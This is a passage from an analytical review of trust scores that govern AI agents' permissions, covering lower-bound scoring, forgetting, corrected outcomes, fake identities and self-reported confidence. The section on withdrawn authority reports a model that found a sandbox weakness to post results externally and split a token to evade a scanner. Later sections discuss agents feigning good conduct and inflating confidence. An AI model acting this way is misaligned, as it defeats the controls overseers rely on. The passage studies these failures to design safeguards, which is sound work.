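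The obvious fix is to use both triggers, one for a sudden drop and one for a score that has stayed too low. Shihab and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. In their tests of TRAP's other settings, raising the margin for promotion from 0.03 to 0.07 lengthened the wait after recovery from 9.2 to 12.6 intervals, and requiring four readings instead of two lengthened it from 9.5 to 11.7.

TRAP also makes an agent's authority depend on its history. In one test, two agents with the same trust, stability and risk, and therefore the same readiness (0.536), ended at levels 0 and 3 because they had come from different levels. Any rule that sets a higher threshold for granting authority than for withdrawing it has this effect to some degree. If permission to make payments is granted at 0.95 and withdrawn below 0.94, an agent scoring 0.945 may make payments if its score has fallen from above 0.95,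 but not if it is still rising towards 0.95.

The study used randomly generated signals rather than real agents, and its levels carried no actual permissions. The results are good evidence of how the rule behaves, because its failure under slow decline follows from its definition. They do not show how often real agents decline slowly.

A trigger based on sudden drops would also work poorly with a lower-bound score. One failure lowers the ten-task refund agent's score by 0.11, which is enough to set off a trigger at 0.10. The same failure lowers the hundred-task agent's score by only 0.01, so that agent would need about ten failures within one interval to set off the trigger. An operator who wants to catch a sudden change in an established agent should watch its recent failure rate separately.

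### A failure penalty that never fades

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) changes the score itself so that trust falls faster than it rises. The method keeps a separate trust value for each of five "layers": whether the agent makes accurate claims, cooperates, keeps to its role, is accountable to others, and follows the organisation's rules. Each value is the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. After each check, the method multiplies both parameters by a forgetting factor γ, then adds 1 to a for a success or ω to b for a failure. With ω = 3, one failure counts as much as three successes.

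Suppose an agent passes a share ρ of its checks. On average, each update changes a to γa + ρ and b to γb + ω(1 − ρ). The values stop changing when

a = ρ / (1 − γ) and b = ω(1 − ρ) / (1 − γ)

The factor 1 − γ cancels in the mean, which leaves

long-run trust = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.9 and ω = 3, this is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. A reliability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of success, and weighting failures by 3 cuts those odds to 3 to 1.

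Trust in the agent stays near 0.75 however long it works. The lower-bound score also starts well below the agent's true reliability, but its penalty shrinks as the agent works longer. The table uses a uniform prior and no forgetting.

| Record | Lower-bound score, k = 2 | Mean with failures weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
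| Same success rate for ever | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The weighted mean ranks the ten-task agent far ahead of the hundred-task agent, while the lower bound ranks them the other way around. Weighting failures doesn't change the score of an agent with no failures, so it doesn't protect against one that has only been lucky so far. For an agent with a long record, it has the same effect as a stricter threshold. To hold a long-run trust of 0.95 with ω = 3, an agent needs 57 successes per failure, a reliability of 0.983. An operator who wants that standard could raise the threshold instead, which would be easier to explain.

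Forgetting reduces the contrast because it limits how much evidence a record can hold. With the simulation's γ = 0.985, a record never counts for more than about 67 outcomes. For an agent with a reliability of 0.9, a lower-bound score with k = 2 and the same forgetting factor would settle near 0.83, so part of the score's penalty would also become permanent.

To decide on permissions, the method first lowers the trust in each layer when a layer it depends on is weak. It then combines the layers with a type of average that the lowest value dominates. If four layers stand at 0.75 and the accuracy layer has fallen to 0.125, the ordinary average is 0.63, while this average is 0.16 with equal weights, before the adjustment for dependence. Each capability has its own threshold for the combined score and can have further thresholds for particular layers. The system recalculates the scores at each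 step and revokes a capability as soon as the agent no longer meets its thresholds.

The design targets agents that stay agreeable while their work goes wrong. Nipu and colleagues simulated one such agent 400 times. At step 80, the share of accuracy checks it passed fell from about 90% to 30%, but it still passed 93% of its behaviour checks. The system revoked its high-risk capability an average of 3.1 steps later. A rule based only on behaviour would have left the capability in place.

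That response was probably fast as much because of the threshold as because of the method. Under the update rule, trust in the accuracy layer alone would take about ten steps to fall from 0.75 to the threshold of 0.55. The combined score must therefore have been close to the threshold before anything went wrong, so honest agents might also lose the capability by chance. Nipu and colleagues do not report a false revocation rate. The simulation also assumes that some check detects the agent's errors, which is the hard part in practice.

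### Does the score carry its evidence?

An operator who receives a score from someone else can allow for uncertainty only if the score comes with some measure of the evidence behind it. Two proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, treat this differently. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months, and neither is an adopted standard.

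The first, Hood (2026), *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, defines how systems should exchange trust scores for agents. In the June 2026 version, a score is one number from 0 to 1, signed by the organisation that calculated it. The organisation may add separate values for aspects such as identity and past behaviour. The format has no field for the number of tasks behind the score or for its uncertainty. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, so a score of 0.50 can mean either no record or a mixed one, as can Marsh's trust value of zero.

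The format requires each score to include the time it was calculated, and it recommends more recent scores for riskier actions. A score can be up to 24 hours old for a read-only query, 5 minutes old for an action that changes an outside system, and 30 seconds old for a payment. But a recent score can rest on very little evidence. An organisation could recalculate a score from the same five tasks every 30 seconds and stay within all three limits.

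Hood leaves each recipient to decide what a given score permits, so a person need not approve the grant. Separately, if nobody has verified which organisation an agent belongs to, it may only query documents and knowledge bases unless it has a special certificate. The October version, which Hood also submitted as an individual, still lets the organisation that issues the score choose how to calculate it.

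*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes five scores instead of one. They measure whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, whether it asks for help at the right moments, whether it finishes its work, how rarely it has to undo its own actions, and whether it adapts after a refusal. Each score starts at 0.5 and is reported with the number of sessions it is based on. The combined score is flagged as low-confidence if any of the five has fewer than 20 sessions, and the system is not allowed to recommend more authority while a relevant score has too few sessions.

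In Sato's worked example, a travel-booking agent has a combined score of 0.79 after 10 sessions, fewer than the 20 required for a recommendation. After 30 sessions its combined score is 0.87. The system recommends raising its authority from level 2 to level 3, and a person reviews the evidence and approves. The agent reached its goal in 26 of the 30 sessions, so its completion score is also 0.87. With k = 2, the lower-bound score for that completion record would be 0.72. A 20-session minimum, like provisional ratings in chess, allows for uncertainty much more crudely than a lower bound does.

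A person must approve every rise in the agent's ceiling, and operators cannot switch this rule off. Only the least urgent reductions may be automatic. More urgent ones need a person's approval, which seems backwards, since they follow events such as a policy violation. Operators may write policies that use the scores to widen an agent's access below its ceiling. For example, an agent permitted in principle to read health data might gain actual access once two of its scores are high enough, without anyone making a new decision.

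The scores also drift back towards 0.5 when an agent is idle. After 45 days without work, the booking agent's combined score falls from 0.87 to 0.71, though it keeps its level. For agents below 0.5, Sato's rules conflict. One forbids a score from rising without new evidence, and another lets a low score recover to 0.5 while the agent is idle. Keeping the mean and widening the distribution around it, as Glicko does, would avoid this conflict.

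The third system is already in use, according to its developer. Schachter, in *Earned Autonomy*, describes how he manages agents that help to run his game-development business. His system keeps a Beta record for each agent and each category of task, and it calculates uncertainty as subjective logic does, from the number of outcomes alone. An agent needs both enough trust and little enough uncertainty:

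| Level | Trust (posterior mean) | Uncertainty | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | At least 0.85 | At most 0.15 | Act at once |
| Soft-execute | At least 0.75 | At most 0.25 | Act after 10–20 minutes unless the user cancels |
| Draft | All other cases | All other cases | Propose actions for approval |
| Restricted | Below 0.60 | Below 0.40 | Observe and report only |

If the user approves every draft without changes, an agent can reach soft-execute after 6 approvals and auto-execute after 12. After 12, there is still a 12% chance that its reliability is below 0.85, and its lower-bound score with k = 2 is 0.80. The agent's trust passes 0.85 after only 5 approvals, so the uncertainty requirement almost entirely determines when it gains these permissions.

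A second check still asks the user to approve a particular action if stakes × (1 − trust) × uncertainty is high. As an agent's record grows, its uncertainty approaches zero and so does this product, even if the agent has failed 40% of the time. So the trust thresholds have to keep such an agent from acting alone.

Schachter counts a rejection as two failures, so two rejections in a row put a new agent in the restricted level, where it can no longer propose anything and so cannot improve its record. A crude but workable forgetting rule prevents permanent lock-out. After a week without updates, the system multiplies both Beta parameters by 0.95 each day, but never lowers either below 1. About 12 days after the second rejection, the agent's uncertainty is back above 0.40, and it may propose drafts again.

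The user judges individual drafts, but the system promotes and demotes agents automatically. Schachter reports that after a provider updated its model, one agent's emails got worse and the system moved the agent from auto-execute back to draft within two weeks. This is one developer's account of his own system, without a comparison, so it shows that the approach can work in a small business but not how reliably it does.

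| System | Evidence that comes with the score | Who grants more authority |
|---|---|---|
| Hood | Time of calculation | Each recipient, by its own rules |
| Sato | Number of sessions and a low-confidence flag | A person, although policies can widen access below the ceiling |
| Schachter | Beta counts and uncertainty | The system, automatically |

None of the three subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. An operator could calculate a lower-bound score directly from Schachter's counts. If the score is a simple success rate, an operator could also approximate a lower bound from Sato's session counts, but not from Hood's format.

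### Authority withdrawn and partly restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which a company took authority away from an agent and later restored some of it. The company had given staff limited access to a model that could work alone for long periods. In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token, so it split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later.

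After incidents like these, OpenAI paused all internal access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the entire session and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

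People withdrew access because of what the model had done and restored it because the safeguards had changed. No published trust score governed either decision, and a score that counted successes and failures would have been a poor substitute for their judgment. Suppose a model had completed 998 of 1,000 tasks acceptably and had broken out of its sandbox in the other two. Its lower-bound score with k = 2 would be 0.99, high enough for all three actions in the refund shop. An operator therefore needs a separate rule that suspends an agent after a single severe violation, whatever its score.

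## What the standard deviation does not measure

The lower-bound score is based on the assumption that an agent's past outcomes are accurately recorded, independent samples of the behaviour the operator is about to authorise. If they are, the posterior standard deviation measures how far luck could have moved the agent's observed success rate. It does not measure whether the past tasks resemble the new ones, whether the agent has since changed, or whether somebody has distorted the record. Any of these problems can make the score badly wrong while the standard deviation stays small. Raising k then helps little, because k multiplies a standard deviation that is already close to zero.

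Outcomes can be dependent even when no one is dishonest. Suppose the agent with 90 successes in 100 refunds handled them in ten batches of ten, and each batch relied on one policy document, so the refunds in a batch all succeeded or all failed. The shop then has only ten independent outcomes, nine of them good, and the score with k = 2 should be 0.63 rather than 0.83. The shop can correct for this by counting outcomes with a shared cause as one.

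### Different tasks

An agent that has paid 200 small refunds without a mistake has a score of 0.985, but that score is little evidence of how well it handles disputed refunds. If the agent then handles five disputed refunds and gets two wrong, its combined record is 203 of 205, and its score of 0.969 is still high enough for it to make payments alone. A separate record for disputed refunds would be 3 of 5, with a score of 0.22.

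The obvious remedy is therefore to keep a separate record for each kind of task. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) estimated how much this helps an operator choosing among agents. They used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as payments, music and notes. The agent with the best overall record averaged 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each of the seven apps raised the average to 0.784. Choosing the best agent for each individual task, which no operator could do in advance, would have raised it to 0.933.

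The gain of 0.041 is probably an overestimate. Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the agents and to measure their performance, so choosing by app could not have come out worse than choosing one agent for everything. With only 24 tasks per agent and app, some agents probably came first by luck. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was 0.010. Both figures are for choosing between agents. An operator who sets permissions has a stronger reason to keep records separate, because an agent could otherwise get permission for work it has never done on the basis of one high score.

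Separate records take longer to build. At a threshold of 0.95, a flawless agent needs 58 tasks of each kind, or 406 for seven kinds. Xia and Wang study a compromise, in which an agent's record on one skill borrows from its record on a related one:

estimate = (n₁r₁ + βn₂r₂) / (n₁ + βn₂)

Here n₁ and r₁ are the number of tasks and the success rate on the skill in question, n₂ and r₂ are the corresponding values for the related skill, and β is the weight given to borrowed evidence. In their simulations, borrowing helped most when agents differed greatly and had few tasks per skill. With one task per skill, it reduced the average gap to the best available agent from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as records grew, and borrowing made results worse when the skills were unrelated.

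Borrowing also makes the estimate easier to manipulate. If an agent has never attempted a skill, n₁ is zero, β cancels out, and the estimate equals r₂. A single success at an easy skill then counts as a perfect record at a hard one, however small β is. In a test based on the AppWorld results, an agent with a perfect record on note-taking and no record on phone tasks won the phone tasks, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Refusing to borrow for agents with no direct evidence brought it back to 0. Xia and Wang show that an agent can still get around this rule, but only with much more effort.

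The estimate has no prior and no penalty for uncertainty, and adding both partly fixes the weakness. If β is 0.1 and the shop adds borrowed outcomes to a uniform prior, one easy success leaves the score for disputed refunds at 0, but about 575 easy successes would still raise it to 0.95. The shop should also cap how much an agent can borrow. If borrowed outcomes can count for no more than ten tasks, easy work alone can raise the score to 0.76 at most, and the agent must handle at least 48 disputed refunds without a failure to qualify.

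### Change over time

Suppose an agent has succeeded in 990 of 1,000 tasks, which gives it a score of 0.982. Its developer then installs a new model that succeeds only 80% of the time. The old successes keep the score above 0.95 for about 170 more tasks, and the agent fails about 35 of them.

A forgetting factor shortens this delay. With a factor of 0.98, an outcome from 50 tasks ago counts about a third as much as a new one, and the total weight of the record approaches 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50 tasks. If the uniform prior keeps its full weight, a perfect agent's posterior approaches Beta(51, 1), and its score levels off at 0.943 without ever reaching 0.95.

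| Forgetting factor | Weight of a long record | Highest score for a perfect agent, k = 2 | Flawless tasks needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 tasks | 0.868 | Never |
| 0.98 | 50 tasks | 0.943 | Never |
| 0.99 | 100 tasks | 0.971 | 85 |
| 0.995 | 200 tasks | 0.985 | 68 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | Unlimited | Approaches 1 | 58 |

Discounting the prior as well would remove the ceiling by making the imaginary failure fade away. A perfect agent's standard deviation would then approach zero, which is not justified when the system retains data from only 50 tasks.

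A factor of 0.99 lets a perfect agent qualify, but an agent that fails exactly once in every hundred tasks would lose the payment permission for nearly 30 tasks after each failure. An operator who wants a short memory has to accept a lower threshold, a smaller k or frequent interruptions.

Forgetting can distort the estimate itself, depending on what replaces the old evidence. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models an estimate that moves towards the agent's true skill as observations arrive and back towards a starting level as they go stale. It settles at

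(η × true skill + δ × starting level) / (η + δ)

where η is the rate of observation and δ is the rate of forgetting. With η = 10, δ = 2 and a true skill of 0.80, the estimate settles at 0.75 if the starting level is 0.5 and at 0.667 if it is 0. More work at the same rate does not close the gap.

An operator that knows about a change can give the agent's earlier record less weight. On the day of the model update, the shop could count the 1,000 old tasks as only ten. The agent's score would drop from 0.982 to 0.75, so it could still read order files without approval but would need approval for messages and payments. After 52 flawless tasks, it would regain all its permissions. This works only if providers announce their updates.

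Otherwise the operator has to watch the agent's recent failure rate. An agent with a reliability of 0.99 has a 0.1% chance of failing three or more of 20 tasks, while one that has dropped to 0.80 has a 79% chance. Slow drift is harder to catch this way. Azevedo suggests setting the interval between checks by dividing the agent's margin above the required quality by its rate of decline. In a reconstructed software workflow, a margin of 0.064 and a decline of 0.012 per period gave an interval of about five periods. The formula overestimated the safe interval by about 20% in simulations, so an operator should check somewhat sooner than it suggests.

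### Outcomes that a reviewer has corrected

Azevedo uses the term masking for the distortion that arises when a log records only corrected results. When a reviewer catches a share c of the errors,

corrected success rate = raw success rate + (1 − raw success rate) × c

In Azevedo's example, a reviewer catching 70% of errors raises an agent's apparent success rate from 0.667 to 0.90. The 0.667 is an estimate from the forgetting model above, which understates the agent's true skill of 0.80. With the same reviewer, an agent with a true success rate of 0.80 would have an apparent rate of 0.94.

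A more careful reviewer makes the problem worse. If the shop's staff catch 90% of this agent's errors, the log shows 98% success. After 200 refunds, the lower-bound score is 0.953 when calculated from the log, but would be 0.74 if calculated from the agent's own proposals. The shop uses the score from the log and lets the agent pay out refunds alone. Once the staff stop checking, one refund in five goes wrong. The standard deviation shrank correctly as the log grew, but it measured uncertainty about the combined success rate of the agent and its reviewer. In Azevedo's simulations, a rule that relied on corrected outcomes granted 36% too much authority.

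Azevedo's remedy is to log the outcome at every handover twice, before and after correction. The outcome before correction is only partly observable, because nobody marks the errors that the reviewer missed. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, and the shop counts each proposal that staff leave unchanged as a success. If staff catch 90% of errors, the agent appears to succeed 82% of the time, but if they catch only 20%, it appears to succeed 96% of the time. The shop can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors, then divide the share of corrected proposals by that rate to estimate the true error rate. In the second case, 4% divided by 0.2 gives 20%. The shop could instead have a second person examine a random sample of proposals in full, which is slower but doesn't require estimating the catch rate.

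The score can also understate an agent's reliability when agents pass work along a chain. An agent that handles 95% of sound inputs correctly, but receives faulty inputs 10% of the time, will succeed in about 86% of its tasks. If the record doesn't account for faulty inputs, the previous agent's mistakes are counted as this agent's failures.

Azevedo's tests compare the formulas with simulations built on the same assumptions, including a fixed catch rate and agents that do not adapt to the reviewer. The arithmetic of masking still holds, but the size of the effect in a real workflow depends on how carefully people review.

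### Good conduct until the stakes rise

An agent, or the person who controls it, may behave well to gain authority and then abuse it. During probation, the agent's record is indistinguishable from that of an honest agent with no failures.

A stricter k slightly raises the share of admitted agents that plan to misbehave. Suppose one applicant in fifty plans to misbehave later and makes no mistakes until then, while the others are honest and have a reliability of 0.99. If probation requires 58 flawless tasks, all the planners pass but only 56% of the honest agents do, so planners make up 3.5% of those admitted. With k = 3, probation lengthens to 78 tasks and the planners' share rises to 4.3%.

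Whether a good record deters misconduct depends on what the agent's controller stands to lose. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an agent's reputation has two parts, its level and the depth of the record behind it, and improvements in either bring the agent more business. An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of business in every period. A dishonest one takes a share θ of the money entrusted to it, once, and then restarts with a poor reputation. If income in the next period is worth β times as much as income now, a permanent extra dollar of business adds

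f + βf + β²f + … = f / (1 − β)

to the value of staying honest, and θ to the gain from misconduct. When θ is larger, a better reputation makes misconduct more tempting. This simple comparison holds when each task barely changes the agent's reputation.

With the model's baseline values of 0.06 for f and 0.7 for θ, the effect of a good record reverses at a β of about 0.91. At a β of 0.95, the extra dollar is worth 1.20 to an honest agent, so a good record strengthens the incentive to stay honest. At 0.90 it is worth only 0.60, and the agents with the best records become the most tempted to cheat. A provider that plans to leave the market soon has a low β, and its agent's record would not show this.

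Limiting the money within an agent's reach lowers the gain from misconduct. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves does the same, but honest agents also have to pay to hold one. In Gatta and colleagues' model, if locking up a deposit costs 5% of its value per period, the busiest agent's deposit would have to be about 62% of the money entrusted to it to make misconduct unprofitable without counting on its future income. Holding that deposit would take just over half of the fee the agent earns when honest. A smaller deposit is enough if the agent values its future business.

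### Abandoned and multiple identities

A low starting score discourages a provider from abandoning a bad record and returning under a new name, but it also reduces honest newcomers' income. Suppose a provider earns $1 for each refund its agent pays on its own and nothing while the agent is on probation. With k = 2 and a threshold of 0.95, giving up an established identity costs the provider $58, the income from 58 refunds. The agent's cap at that point is $38 per refund, so the loss exceeds the gain from one dishonest refund but not from two, and it deters cheating only if the shop notices quickly.

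Every honest newcomer pays the same $58. If a hundred honest agents join for each one that would otherwise have cheated and returned under a new name, they give up $5,800 in total to deter that one agent. A sceptical prior burdens honest newcomers in the same way. Verified identities reduce this burden because the shop can link misconduct to the provider and need not treat every new name as a possible old offender.

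The lower-bound score can encourage controllers to re-register their agents under new identities. An agent with 58 successes and then two failures needs 67 more flawless tasks to regain a score of 0.95, while a new identity needs 58. Its controller therefore gains by starting again, even if the agent is honest and was just unlucky. A registration fee greater than the income from nine tasks would remove the advantage in this case, but not for agents with worse records.

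A provider can also run many identities at once. A single agent with a reliability of 0.90 has a 0.2% chance of completing probation without a failure, but if the provider registers a hundred copies, the chance that at least one does so is 20%. That copy's score accurately summarizes its own tasks, but it is misleading because it leaves out the other 99 records. Copies of the same agent should share one record, and spending limits should apply to the provider as a whole.

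In open markets, a provider can also create fake buyers, whose praise raises the average and narrows the posterior. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for a rating that fake buyers could not inflate cheaply. They collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from a system through which agents buy online services. Their rating starts from the providers a buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay the same providers, and follows those buyers' payments to providers the first buyer has not paid. The amounts paid limit how much trust can flow along each route. Fake buyers therefore have to spend real money at honest providers, and the rating they create cannot exceed their total spending there, no matter how many fake buyers there are.

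The test covered 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them.

| Rating method | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of putting a fake provider first for all 813 buyers | Cost as a share of the buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |
| Number of similar buyers who pay the provider | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |

Anduin predicted choices about as well as the simpler method and was 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Protection was much weaker for a single target. It cost an attacker $291 to reach first place for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. The test measures which provider a buyer chose next, not whether the provider did the work well.

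Honest newcomers are again among those disadvantaged, because a new provider has no rating until a buyer with a provider in common has paid it. An operator that judges outcomes itself, as the refund shop does, can keep all fake praise out of the score by excluding outside reports.

### Confidence that the agent reports itself

Some systems ask an agent how confident it is before each action and let it proceed if its stated confidence is high enough. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule rewards exaggeration, although the rule appears to fill a gap in the trust score, which describes an agent's average performance and contains little information about the request at hand.

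Suppose training penalises an agent for inaccurate confidence by the squared difference between its report r and the outcome, scored 1 or 0. If the true chance of success is p, the average penalty is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when the agent reports r = p. Now add a reward for acting without approval, which the agent receives only if r reaches a threshold t. Raising the report from p to t adds (t − p)² to the penalty, so exaggeration pays when

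reward for acting alone > weight on accuracy × (t − p)²

At a threshold of 0.95, an agent with an 80% chance of success needs to exaggerate by 0.15, which adds only 0.0225 to the penalty. Accuracy would have to count more than 44 times as much as acting autonomously to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Training that rewards both accuracy and autonomous action can push the agent's reports upwards even if the agent isn't scheming.

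The trilemma in the title is that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without approval if some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the threshold. It can ask for permission, exaggerate its confidence, or choose safer and less useful actions. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The condition for exaggeration is more informative to an operator because it shows how weak an accuracy penalty is when the gap is small.

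Small exaggerations are also the hardest to detect, because the number of tasks needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the exaggeration. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 270 tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.15 with 5% error rates, while one of 0.05 could take 2,400.

One of Sato's five scores checks whether confidence matches results on average, which leaves another loophole. An agent that succeeds at every easy task and 80% of hard ones could report 90% confidence every time. If it attempted equal numbers of each, its reports would match its overall success rate exactly but would be useless for deciding which tasks to check.

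Lovén and colleagues identify two remedies, binding commitments and a separation of roles. Both keep reports accurate by giving up full autonomy. An operator can also require both a high report and a high lower-bound score for the kind of task. The agent still has a reason to exaggerate, but an inflated report cannot get it a permission if its record gives it too low a score.
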